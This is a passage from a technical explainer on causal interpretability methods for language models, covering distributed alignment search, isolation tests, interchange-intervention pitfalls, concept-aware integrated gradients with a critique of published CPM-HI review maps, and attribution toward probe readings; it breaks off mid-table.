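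The best method, multi-task DAS, is ordinary DAS with isolation added to its loss. For each swap, ordinary DAS learns only from a prompt about the target attribute. Multi-task DAS also learns from prompts about the others, whose answers should stay the same:

$$L=L_{\text{cause}}+\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{\text{other attributes}}L_{\text{iso}},$$

where $k$ is the number of attributes. The same addition would suit a service site. The researcher could penalise any change in the effect of food, noise or ambiance during the search, instead of discovering it afterwards.

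High accuracy on ordinary swaps does not guarantee that a site carries only one concept, as the improvement from multi-task training shows. In one result, swapping the site found for continent also changed the model's answer about the time zone 62 percent of the time. Training for isolation mostly fixed such problems, except between country and language and between latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with these pairs, which suggests the difficulty lies in how Llama2 stores the facts rather than in any one method.

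If a swap changes the country of Paris to Japan, the model may also change the city's language to Japanese. RAVEL counts this as a failure of isolation, although a person might call it a correct inference. This strict standard is easier to defend for food and service, because a rude waiter can serve a good meal.

The size and position of the site also matter. Larger sites generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score, but multi-task DAS did well using only 4 percent of the vector's dimensions. Wu and colleagues chose CPM-HI's large slices only for how well swaps predicted the output, and RAVEL suggests that this choice may have made isolation worse. RAVEL's results for the country attribute also show why both scores are needed to compare layers. Cause was already fairly high at layer 8 of 32, but Iso was only 0.5 there and rose to 0.8 at layer 16.

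The 2025 shared task reused three of RAVEL's city attributes with newer models. Arad and colleagues report similar results for DAS in Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. In Gemma-2, DAS averaged 75 percent for continent, 62 for language and 57 for country, compared with 45 to 49 for swapping the whole vector. Country was also the hardest attribute in Llama-3.1. These results suggest that country remains hard to separate in newer models, but the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2024 because they come from different models, omit half of the city attributes and are averaged over layers.

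### Subspace swaps can activate dormant pathways

A site can pass the basic test for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, and a small network shows the problem. Let $x$ be 1 if the service is good and 0 if it is bad. The network has three hidden units and one output:

$$a=x,\qquad b=0,\qquad c=x,\qquad \text{output}=2b+c.$$

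Unit $c$ alone determines the output. Unit $a$ holds the service value but does not affect the output, and $b$ could affect the output but is always zero.

Now take a base with bad service, whose state is (0, 0, 0), and a source with good service, whose state is (1, 0, 1). A search might propose the direction that lies halfway between $a$ and $b$. Swapping the position along that direction moves $a$ and $b$ by half a unit each:

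| What the swap replaces | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $a$ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $b$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The direction between $a$ and $b$ | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |

The last swap gives exactly the right output without changing $c$. It uses the service information in $a$ to push $b$ to a value that $b$ never has on a real review. Word scores computed through this direction would measure a route that carries nothing when the model runs normally.

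Zhengxuan Wu, who also led the work on CPM-HI, and other researchers argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an "illusion" was too broad because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The reply is partly right, because information in real networks often spreads across units, including some that later layers don't use. A site that includes such units is imprecise but not necessarily wrong. The direction in the example is misleading because nothing useful remains once the unused part is removed.

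A researcher can check for this by splitting the learned direction into the part that the next layers ignore and the part they respond to, then repeating the swap with only the second part. In the example, only $b$ remains, and the swap has no effect. If the swap still works, the researcher should also confirm that the remaining part varies with service across ordinary reviews. If the swap fails, the site is suspect, but the reply is a reason to investigate further before rejecting it.

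CPM-HI is less exposed to this problem than DAS because it copies a fixed slice rather than searching for a direction that happens to produce the right output. Its training may still create pathways that affect the output mainly after a swap, so the comparison with ordinary reviews is worth making for CPM-HI too.

### Flexible maps can fit almost any causal account

The rotation in DAS is a linear map that can only turn the space, but the definition of a successful swap doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, some non-linear map can align almost any network with any causal account of the task.

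The reason is that a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. Suppose the reviews differ only in whether the food and service are good, and each of the four combinations produces a different hidden state:

1. The map assigns each hidden state a pair of labels, such as "good food, bad service".
2. A swap changes the second label to "good service".
3. The map looks up the hidden state of a review with good food and good service, and puts that state into the model.

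The output is then correct because it comes from the hidden state of a real review with the required values, even if the model has no separate representation of service. The same trick would work for almost any other concept, including one that doesn't affect the model's rating.

Arad and colleagues cite this result when they warn about the non-linear methods in the shared task. The usual answer is to keep the map linear. This rules out the lookup table, but it assumes that the model stores concepts linearly, so a linear search may miss a concept stored in some other way. A linear map is not a complete defence either, because DAS could find working sites even in networks with random weights when the hidden layer was very wide.

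A researcher should repeat the search on a network with random weights, and again on the real model with the concept labels shuffled. The original site should do much better than the site found in either control. Testing on reviews unlike those used in the search, as RAVEL does with new entities and new prompts, also shows whether the map has only memorised its examples.

CPM-HI has no flexible map, because its sites are plain slices of the vector. But its training can change every weight in the copy, which gives it even more freedom than such a map would. Its swap scores are therefore evidence only about the copy's internal states.

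### Swapped states may never occur naturally

Huang and colleagues prefer interchange interventions to inserting arbitrary numbers because the replacement is a value the site could actually take. But combining that value with the rest of the hidden state may still create a state that no text produces.

A model might have hidden states made of two numbers, always with length 1. If the base state is (1, 0) and the source state is (0, 1), copying the second number from source to base gives (1, 1), which has a length of about 1.41. Each number is normal on its own, but the model never produces this pair. Similarly, in a review classifier, a slice copied from a review that describes good service may end up beside hidden states for the words "rude waiter".

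In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure from a model's ordinary states. Harmless departures have no effect on later layers, while harmful ones activate pathways that are normally inactive. The researchers reduce the harmful kind by adding a loss that keeps swapped states closer to natural ones.

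Without retraining anything, a researcher can measure how far each swapped state lies from the nearest state produced by an ordinary review. They can compare this with the typical distance between one ordinary review's state and its nearest neighbour. If the service effect is just as strong among swaps within that typical distance, unusual states are unlikely to explain it. Choosing a source review that agrees with the base review on food, noise and ambiance should bring more swaps within that distance.

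This objection is weaker for CPM-HI than for a search in a finished model, because mixed states occur throughout the copy's training. But the attribution maps describe unswapped reviews, so the tests will be less informative about the maps if the copy handles swapped states differently.

### Why a site can carry a concept and barely move the output

A site can also contain a concept but hardly affect the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) explains this by splitting the effect of a change into three factors.

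Let $p$ be the model's output probabilities, and let $r$ be a list with a 1 for each output that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other output. For a language model, these might be words that express trust. Add a small change $v$ to the hidden state, and let $J$ convert it into changes in the raw scores behind the probabilities. The total probability of the marked outputs then changes by approximately

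$$\text{Cov}_p(r,Jv)=\underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\times\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\times\underbrace{\text{Corr}_p(r,Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

Here $\sigma_p$ is a standard deviation that gives more weight to likely outputs. The equation is the ordinary rule that a covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation.

**Capacity** measures how much the change affects the output. Later layers are sensitive to changes in relatively few directions. Shafran and Geva studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and estimated that this sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, or about 1 percent of the vector's dimensions. A probe can read a concept from any of the other directions, but changing those has little effect on the output.

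**Responsiveness** measures how much the current text allows the concept to change the output. If the marked outputs have total probability $q$, responsiveness is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. It is 0.5 when $q$ is 50 percent, but only about 0.1 when $q$ is 1 or 99 percent. The same formula applies to a star rating. If a scathing review has a 1 percent chance of four or five stars, even a perfect service site may barely raise that chance, because the rest of the review is so negative.

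**Alignment** measures whether the change favours the marked outputs over others. A negative value means the change makes the concept less likely. The best direction for a concept varied greatly from text to text. In early layers, one text's best direction, when applied to another text, had less than a tenth of the alignment of that text's own best direction. In later layers, it had at most 40 percent.

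A sensitive position is not always the right one to change. For example, Shafran and Geva told a model that box A is blue and box B is green, then asked for the colour of box A. They added a direction for "green" at each position. The final position had the highest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", seven positions earlier. The estimated effect on the answer was 3.2 times larger at "green" than at the final position.

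They then tested the three factors on 16,000 passages of web text and 50 concepts. They represented each concept by the difference between the average hidden state on texts that express it and the average on neutral texts. For each factor, they compared cases in the top quarter with those in the bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84 percent and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. Low alignment could reverse the effect, and when all three factors were low, it was about zero.

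These experiments added a direction to the hidden state rather than swapping in values from a source text. The equation still applies to small swaps, because a swap also adds a vector, the difference between source and base within the site. Large swaps may not follow the equation, and there is no reason to expect the percentages to carry over to restaurant reviews.

Shafran and Geva also used the analysis to find the directions with the most capacity for each concept, then trained a probe on only those directions. Its median accuracy at detecting concepts was 90.4 percent, compared with 93.8 percent for an ordinary probe. But adding its direction to the hidden state was more effective at making the model express the concept while still writing fluently, with a median improvement ranging from 17 percent in Llama to 118 percent in Gemma. A researcher who starts from a probe for service could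 apply the same restriction before running any swaps.

For the basic test, the choice of base reviews matters as much as the choice of site. If most of them have one or five stars, a site that does carry the service concept could seem to have no effect. It is better to include reviews with middling ratings and report their results separately. It is also better to check first that the original classifier's rating changes when a person edits what the review says about service. If the edit changes the rating and the swap doesn't, the site is probably the problem.

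## Computing word importance through one concept

The tests so far can show that a site carries the service concept and affects the rating, but not which words in a review determine what the site contains. To score the words, Wu and colleagues adapted integrated gradients, a method Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs (*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 2017).

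### From one gradient to an average of many

The gradient at the finished review can be zero for a word that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with a single input. Its output equals the input up to 1 and then stays at 1. Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the input should get a score of 1. But the gradient is 0 when the input is 2, because small changes to the input there don't change the output. Something similar can happen in a review that calls the food superb, delicious and unforgettable. If the probability of five stars is already close to 1, a small change to any one of these words barely affects it.

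Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a blank text and measuring the gradient at many points on the way to the real one. Let $x$ be the numbers that represent the review and $x^0$ the numbers that represent the blank. (The literature calls the blank the "baseline", which has nothing to do with the base input of an interchange intervention.) A mixture of the two is

$$x(\alpha)=x^0+\alpha\,(x-x^0),$$

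which is the blank when $\alpha=0$ and the review when $\alpha=1$. The total change in the output $F$ is the sum of all the small changes along this path, so

$$F(x)-F(x^0)=\int_0^1\frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(x(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha=\sum_j\,(x_j-x^0_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha .$$

The last step is the chain rule, and it splits the change into one term for each input number. That term is the integrated gradient:

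$$\text{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-x^0_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha .$$

In the network with one input, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the score of 1.

The scores always add up to the difference between the output on the review and the output on the blank. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that this property, called completeness, lets a reader treat each score as a portion of that difference. Plain gradients don't have this interpretation.

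The choice of a straight path affects the scores. For example, if a network outputs the smaller of two inputs and the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the first input is the smaller one all along the straight path, so it gets the whole score of 1. Another method changes the inputs one at a time, in each possible order, and averages the results, which gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these two answers "somewhat subjective". They prove that the straight path is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with the same role and the same values. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still rest on assumptions.

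### Keeping only the gradient that passes through the site

To score words for one concept, the restricted version keeps only the influence that passes through the concept's site. Let $H$ be the site, made up of the units $h_1,h_2,\dots$ The gradient through the site is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\bigg|_{\text{through }H}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial H}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_j}=\sum_{k}\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_j}.$$

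The first factor is how strongly the output responds to each unit, with the rest of that layer held fixed. The second is how strongly the input number affects the unit. Suppose a site has two units. The output responds to them at rates of 0.4 and −0.1, and an input number changes them at rates of 0.5 and 1. The gradient through the site is then 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The gradient would be zero if the input number didn't affect the site or the site didn't affect the output.

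Averaging along the same path as before gives the concept-aware score:

$$S^H_j(x)=(x_j-x^0_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x(\alpha))}{\partial H}\cdot\frac{\partial H(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha .$$

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan had already derived this formula for a single hidden unit in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) and named it conductance. They describe it as the flow of attribution through the unit, and score a group of related units by adding up their conductances. A map for the service slice therefore shows the total conductance of the slice's 192 units for each word.

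Dhamdhere and colleagues instead used it to try to work out what each unit did, starting with units that nobody had assigned to a concept. In a sentiment classifier, they found that most units contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both, and that some captured negation. They argued that using the network's own units accounts for the whole prediction, but "may possibly result in less intuitive explanations" than starting from concepts that people define. Wu and colleagues first train the units to represent familiar, named concepts, but their maps are then no longer guaranteed to cover the whole prediction.

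Measuring only how strongly the output responds to the site can give the wrong sign. Suppose a unit equals $-x$ and the output equals the unit. When $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The output's response to the unit is +1 throughout, while the conductance is −1, which matches the change in the output. Similarly, if increasing the service site's value raises the rating, a review that reduces that value will get a lower rating.

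Dhamdhere and colleagues tested this on an image classifier by removing influential filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern) one at a time for 100 images and recording the fall in the predicted label's score. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the fall, compared with 0.49 for the response alone and 0.07 for the filter's activity. The gradient multiplied by the activity had a higher correlation, 0.92, but they had expected this test to favour that measure because it approximates the effect of removing one filter. Removing the filters with the highest conductance changed the predicted label after an average of 3.7 removals. These results support the formula for whole filters in image models, but the experiment didn't test its word-by-word scores in text.

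Adding up a concept's scores over all the words gives a total for the concept. Since the sum of $(x_j-x^0_j)\,\partial H/\partial x_j$ is the rate at which the site changes along the path, the total is

$$T^H(x)=\sum_j S^H_j(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial H}\cdot\frac{dH}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, also from 2018, reports this equivalence between total conductance and integrated gradients along the hidden state's path. A positive total means that the site's change from the blank to the review raised the output, but the review isn't necessarily positive about the concept.

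An auditor can use the same formula with a subspace found by distributed alignment search, without retraining the model. If $R$ is the learned rotation and $D$ keeps the chosen coordinates, as before, the gradient through the subspace is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,R^{-1}DR\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}.$$

The sites for different concepts should all be in the same layer. If the food site were in layer 6 and the service site in layer 10, some influence could pass through both and be counted twice, once in each map.

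### Running it on a review

It isn't possible to mix half of the word "delicious" with half of a blank, so the mixing happens in the vectors that represent the tokens. For the food map, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Look up the vector for each token in the review, and the vector for the padding token, a filler that brings short texts up to a common length. The blank is a text made only of padding.
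2. Mix the review and the blank in 50 different proportions.
3. Run the model on each mixture and compute the gradient of the output with respect to the food slice.
4. Carry that gradient back from the slice to the token vectors, blocking every other route.
5. Take a weighted average over the 50 mixtures and multiply it by the difference between the review and the blank.
6. Add up the 768 scores for each token's vector to get one score per token.

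Software can do step 4 in a single backward pass through the network, without writing out the rate at which each of the slice's 192 numbers changes with every number in the input.

Wu and colleagues chose the 50 mixtures and their weights by Gauss-Legendre integration, a standard way to approximate an integral from a limited number of points. The method spaces the points unevenly between 0 and 1 so that $m$ of them give the exact integral of any polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$. That guarantee doesn't apply to a transformer, whose output isn't a polynomial, but 50 points is within the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues consider practical for integrated gradients.

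To check whether 50 points are enough, a researcher can compute ordinary integrated gradients at the same points, add up the scores, and compare the sum with $F(x)-F(x^0)$. Any gap is numerical error. The sum of the four concept maps is a less useful check because it can also fall short when influence bypasses the sites.

The choice of blank is harder to check. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a blank for which the model's output is near zero, so that the scores describe the input rather than a comparison with something else. Wu and colleagues don't report the model's output on padding. Models normally ignore padding, so a text made only of padding is also unlike anything in the training data. The Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* lists zero vectors, average vectors and neutral text as alternatives, and warns that the choice substantially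 affects the scores.

Another difficulty is that a mixture, such as the point halfway between padding and "delicious", is not the vector of any word, so the model's gradients there may have little to do with its behaviour on real text. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) therefore argue that a straight path may suit word vectors less well than continuous inputs such as images, and that language models need a curved one. The restricted version has the same problem because it uses gradients from the same mixtures.

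### A worked example with two words

Let $d$ measure how much of the word "delicious" is present and $l$ how much of "loud", each running from 0 to 1. The food site holds $f=d$, the noise site holds $n=l$, and the output is

$$F=2f-3n+fn .$$

Good food adds 2 and noise subtracts 3. The last term means that noise lowers the output a little less when the food is good. The blank has neither word, so its output is 0. The review has both, so its output is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0.

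Along the path, $d$ and $l$ both equal $\alpha$. The output responds to the food site at the rate $2+n=2+\alpha$ and to the noise site at the rate $-3+f=-3+\alpha$. The scores are therefore

$$\text{delicious, through food}=\int_0^1(2+\alpha)\,d\alpha=2.5,\qquad \text{loud, through noise}=\int_0^1(-3+\alpha)\,d\alpha=-2.5 .$$

"Loud" gets 0 in the food map and "delicious" gets 0 in the noise map, because neither word affects the other site. The scores add up to 0, as they should. The plain gradients at the finished review would be 3 and −2, which add up to 1. Each word's score includes half of the interaction term, so the food map depends partly on the noise. Without "loud", the score for "delicious" would be 2.

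Changing the blank would also change the scores. If the blank already contained half of each word, the scores would be +1.375 and −1.125, and would no longer balance exactly.

The table shows what happens when something goes wrong in the model. "Delicious" scores 0 in the noise map throughout.

| Version of the model | "Delicious" through food | "Loud" through food | "Loud" through noise | Output | Missing from the maps |
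|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sites | +2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "Loud" also affects the food site: $f=d+0.5l$ | +2.5 | +1.25 | −2.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "Delicious" also reaches the output directly, adding $0.5d$ | +2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same output as the clean model, but $f=d+l$ | +2.5 | +2.5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

In the second version, the mistake in the food site appears in the food map, where "loud" now scores +1.25. The noise score also changes, from −2.5 to −2.25, even though the noise site hasn't changed. The food site now has a higher value, so the interaction term reduces the damage from noise by more. A change in one map therefore doesn't show that its own site has changed.

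The third version has the same maps as the first, even though "delicious" adds an extra 0.5 to the output. Ordinary integrated gradients would give the word its full score of 3. A reader who saw only the two concept maps could not tell that anything was missing.

The last version has the output formula $2f-5n+fn-n^2$. Substituting $f=d+l$ and $n=l$ gives $2d-3l+dl$, as in the clean model, so the two models agree on every input. Ordinary integrated gradients also gives the same scores for both, +2.5 for "delicious" and −2.5 for "loud". In this version, though, "loud" scores +2.5 through food and −5 through noise.

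Attribution researchers usually want models that make identical predictions to receive identical scores, a requirement called implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without it, the scores may reflect a model's architecture as well as its behaviour. Concept-aware attribution deliberately gives up this property because it is meant to describe the route inside the model. The drawback is that two models, such as an original and a retrained copy, can make identical predictions and still produce different concept maps.

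### The published maps

Wu and colleagues applied the method to the mixed review about the loud music and delicious pasta. They scored each word by its influence on the combined class of positive and very positive ratings. The table gives the total for each concept in four versions of the BERT classifier, all of which rated the review neutral. The figures are from the paper's 2022 preprint. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2023.

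| Version | Ambiance | Food | Noise | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | +0.03 | +0.11 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Copy trained without the interchange loss | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.16 |
| Copy trained without the concept-prediction loss | −0.24 | +1.11 | −0.98 | +1.16 |
| Full CPM-HI | −0.61 | −0.88 | −1.34 | +1.75 |

The paper's main text shows the first three versions, and the full CPM-HI is in the appendix. Of those three, only the copy trained without the concept-prediction loss gives totals that match the review. The complaints about the music and decorations lower the rating, while the praise for the food and waiters raises it. The results for individual words mostly make sense too. "Loud" is the most negative word in the noise map, and "friendly" and "waiter" are among the most positive in the service map.

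For a review that complains about noise, the total for noise was +0.31 in the copy trained without the interchange loss, even though its training had made each label readable from its slice. The original classifier's low totals are less informative because its slices were never trained to carry the concepts.

The copy trained without the concept-prediction loss is also the one in which "delicious" wrongly raises the rating through the service concept. Wu and colleagues suggest that such maps could help with debugging. That is a reasonable use if the error is in the model and not in the attribution method, but the map alone can't establish this.

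The paper does not define the totals, which are presumably the sums of the word scores before normalisation. Their units are also unclear. The largest total in the appendix is 2.14, but the probability of a good rating can change by at most 1. Influences through other routes could have cancelled most of that total, or the totals may instead be on the scale of the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

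### The food total changes sign

According to the appendix, the pasta made a good rating less likely in the full CPM-HI, the model that Wu and colleagues recommend. Its food total is −0.88, compared with +1.11 for the copy trained without the concept-prediction loss. The two models had almost the same error on human-edited reviews, so a difference in training that hardly affected how well swaps predicted the classifier's behaviour reversed the explanation of this review.

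The appendix also follows the maps through the training of the full model:

| Passes through the training data | Ambiance | Food | Noise | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.17 | +0.66 | −0.32 | +0.05 |
| 2 | −0.25 | +1.54 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| 3 | −0.49 | +1.52 | −0.97 | +0.49 |
| 4 | −0.69 | +1.41 | −1.92 | +1.14 |
| 5 | −0.77 | +1.25 | −1.63 | +1.28 |
| 6 | −0.66 | +0.62 | −0.90 | +2.14 |
| Final model | −0.61 | −0.88 | −1.34 | +1.75 |

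Wu and colleagues describe the gradients as "rather stable" towards the end of training. That is a fair description of ambiance, but the food total fell at every step after the second and dropped by another 1.50 between the sixth pass and the final model. Every version in the table rated the review neutral, so the predicted rating did not reflect this decline.

The stopping point was also somewhat arbitrary. Wu and colleagues stopped when the cosine distance on a separate set of reviews was no longer improving, even though the other two distances were still falling. A different stopping rule would have produced a different model, possibly one with a positive food total.

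The reversal has several possible causes, and the published numbers aren't enough to distinguish them. One is the use of padding as the blank text. The food total depends on how the food slice changed between the padding and the review, and nobody knows what the slice contains when the model processes padding. Suppose the output rises by 2 for each unit of a food value. If the padding produces a value of 1.4 and the review a value of 1, the food total is 2 × (1 − 1.4) = −0.8, even though the review is positive about the food. In that case, the model would have represented the food correctly, and the negative total would come from comparing the review with padding.

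Another possibility is that words other than "delicious" lowered the total. "Tasteless" describes the decorations here but usually describes food, so it may have lowered the food slice. That would be an error in the model that an engineer would want to know about. In that case, "delicious" could still have a positive score of its own.

Praise for the food may also have moved into the service slice during training. The food total fell as the service total rose, and "delicious" had already appeared under service in the simpler copy. But the service total also fell at the last step, so this explanation doesn't fit every row.

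Finally, the result may vary by chance. Wu and colleagues averaged their error scores over three training runs, but they printed one set of maps per version and did not report how much the maps vary across runs. If the food total ranged from −1 to +1, neither the reassuring map nor the puzzling one would mean much.

A researcher with the trained models could quickly narrow down the explanations. They could test the first by using a short text that mentions none of the four topics as the blank, instead of padding. The individual food scores would show whether "tasteless" was responsible. Repeating the training with different random seeds would test the last explanation. Counting how often the food total agrees with the food label across the test reviews would show whether this review is unusual.

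The reversal weakens the case for calling the representations "very intuitive". Wu and colleagues base that claim on what the maps reveal about CPM-HI, but the intuitive map in the main text comes from a copy trained without one of its three losses. The full model's map would lead a reader to think the diner disliked the food. Since the full model also predicts edits slightly better, a researcher can't find the more sensible map just by choosing the model with the lower error.

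### Why colour doesn't show the sign

The published maps colour each token from red for −1 to green for +1, but the colours don't always show whether "delicious" raised or lowered the rating through the concept of food in the full model. This is because Wu and colleagues first subtract the map's average score from each token's score and divide by the standard deviation, then rescale the results to fit between −1 and +1.

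With five tokens and some invented scores that add up to −0.88, the effect is as follows. The last column assumes that the rescaling divides by the largest absolute value:

| Token | Raw score | After subtracting the mean (−0.18) | Colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| loud | −0.40 | −0.22 | −1.00 |
| tasteless | −0.30 | −0.12 | −0.55 |
| friendly | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.34 |
| delicious | −0.08 | +0.10 | +0.43 |
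| pasta | 0.00 | +0.18 | +0.79 |

The colours show which tokens scored above or below the average for this map, not whether they raised or lowered the rating. "Delicious" appears in green even though it lowered the output slightly, and "pasta" is the greenest token despite having no effect.

The total can help recover the sign of a token's effect. The real review has 24 tokens, counting punctuation and the markers at each end, so a service total of +1.16 gives an average of about +0.05. A green token in that map scored above this average and must have raised the output, so "delicious" probably did have a positive effect through service in the simpler copy, as Wu and colleagues say. Likewise, the noise total was negative, so the red "loud" did lower the output. The sign is uncertain for red tokens in maps with a positive total and green tokens in maps with a negative total, such as the full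 model's food map. The average there is only about −0.04, so the doubt mainly concerns faint colours. This all assumes that the totals are sums of raw scores and that the final rescaling leaves zero unchanged.

Colours also can't show which concept matters more, because each map has its own scale. The original classifier's noise total is +0.04 and the simpler copy's is −0.98, but both maps use the full range of colour. A concept with almost no influence can therefore look as vivid as one that decides the rating. The same problem affects comparisons between two reviews.

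Normalising the scores loses much of what completeness provides. As *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* explains, completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. After centring, the scores in a map always add up to zero, regardless of the concept. Combining the scores for pieces of a word also becomes unreliable. The raw scores for "taste" and "less" add up to a score for "tasteless", but adding the centred scores subtracts the average twice.

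Printing the raw scores solves most of these problems. If the maps need colours, white should mean a score of zero, and all four should share one scale.

### Influence that no map counts

The four slices in the BERT copy fill the whole layer 10 vector for the marker at the start of the text, so anything that affects the rating through that vector has to appear in one of the four maps. If the reviewer complains about the price, "expensive" might show up in red under service, and someone reading the map would mistake it for a comment on the waiters.

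The maps leave out whatever later layers bring in from other tokens. If layer 11 copies information to the marker from the vector for "delicious", that influence bypasses the four slices at layer 10, so none of the maps includes it. RoBERTa's slices are in layer 8, so this can happen in four later layers.

Completeness for conductance holds for a whole layer, and the four slices cover only one token's share of it. The four totals add up to +1.05 for the copy trained without the concept-prediction loss and −1.08 for the full CPM-HI. To see how much is missing, we would need to compare these sums with the difference between the model's output on the review and on the blank. Wu and colleagues don't report that difference, so the maps could cover nearly all of the influence on the rating or only a small part of it.

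GPT-2 should not have this gap. Its four slices fill the final token's vector in the last layer, and the classifier predicts the rating from that vector alone. Every influence on the output has to pass through one of the slices, so the four maps should add up to the full difference. But this makes the problem of unnamed concepts worse, because the effects of price and general enthusiasm must also pass through these slices. The slices' labels can therefore be wrong even if the maps account for the full difference.

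For BERT and RoBERTa, a fifth map would make the missing influence visible. For each token it would show

$$\text{remainder}_j=\text{IG}_j-\sum_{\text{concepts}}S^{H}_j,$$

the ordinary score minus the four concept scores. In the worked example, "delicious" would have a remainder of 0.5 when it also reaches the output directly. It is better to look at this map token by token than to rely on its total, since a large positive remainder for "delicious" could cancel a large negative one for "loud". The calculation needs only one more backward pass for each mixture.

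## Applying the method to larger generative models

The review classifier returns five probabilities, so we can measure how much each word changed the probability of a good rating. But suppose someone gives a chatbot, which returns text, the review that praises the lobster and decor but complains about a rude waiter, then asks whether to book a table there for an anniversary. The chatbot might answer, "The food sounds excellent, but you may want somewhere with warmer service." The word "rude" presumably affected this answer through the concept of service, but it's not obvious which number should measure that effect.

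Most language models generate such an answer one token at a time. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. None of these scores represents whether the answer advises against the restaurant.

The service concept is also harder to locate in a chatbot. One slice of one vector carried it in the BERT copy, but in a chatbot it may be spread across several layers, in the hidden states for "rude" and "waiter" and also for "warmer" once the model has written that word. An interchange intervention that replaces only some of these states may fail because later layers can recover the original value from the rest.

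Counterfactual answers are also difficult to compare. If an editor makes the waiter friendly, the chatbot writes a new answer, perhaps with a different length and no words in common with the old one. Subtracting one answer from the other makes no sense. Even the same prompt can produce different answers, because models usually pick tokens partly at random. A researcher can still measure an effect by choosing a property $g$ of the answer, such as whether it recommends the restaurant, and averaging over many answers $Y$:

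$$\text{effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[g(Y)\mid x'\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[g(Y)\mid x\big].$$

If the chatbot recommends the restaurant in 30 percent of its answers to the original review and 90 percent of its answers to the edited one, the effect is 0.6. A different choice of $g$ could give a very different effect.

### Choosing the target

Before scoring any words, the researcher has to choose what the scores should explain, which is called the target. There are three main options:

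- **A token's score.** The target is the raw score of one token, such as "warmer". Gradients are easy to compute, but the explanation is tied to that wording. The model could have made the same point with "friendlier".
- **A concept's activation.** The target is a number inside the model that measures how strongly the concept is present. This doesn't depend on wording, but it doesn't involve the answer either.
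- **A property of the whole answer.** The target is something like $g$. This is often what people want to know about, but picking tokens breaks the chain of gradients, so the researcher usually has to change the prompt and generate new answers.

When the target is a concept's activation, the restricted gradient measures only how strongly each word affects the site, not how the site affects the output. The scores then show which words introduced the concept into the model's hidden states, whether or not the concept affected the output.

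### Tracing a probe's reading back to its causes

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept's activation as the target of its explanations. In its example, a harassment report written in neutral language quotes a toxic message. The model may sensibly continue the report with the word "removed", but explaining that word's score would not show how the model detected that the message was toxic.

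Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, starts from a probe. For each concept, Palit and colleagues collected 5,000 texts that have it and 5,000 that don't. The difference between the average hidden states of the two groups gives a direction $\theta$, and the probe's reading for a hidden state $h$ is $\theta\cdot h$. The method then works backwards:

1. Replace each feed-forward block with a transcoder, a separate network that imitates the block using a small number of active features.
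2. Hold the attention patterns and other non-linear parts fixed at their values for this prompt. The influence of one feature on another is then a single number.
3. Follow these influences back from the probe's reading, and keep the features that together account for 80 percent of the effect.

The result is an attribution graph, a map of which features feed into which others. It scores internal features rather than words, but each feature belongs to a token position, so the same tracing could produce word scores.

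Palit and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, which are small by current standards. For 50 prompts per concept, they built one graph leading to the probe's reading and another leading to the score of the next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one graph, or in both. The table gives the change in the probe's reading for Gemma, followed by how often the most likely next token changed:

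| Features removed | Toxicity | Sentiment | Reasoning | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
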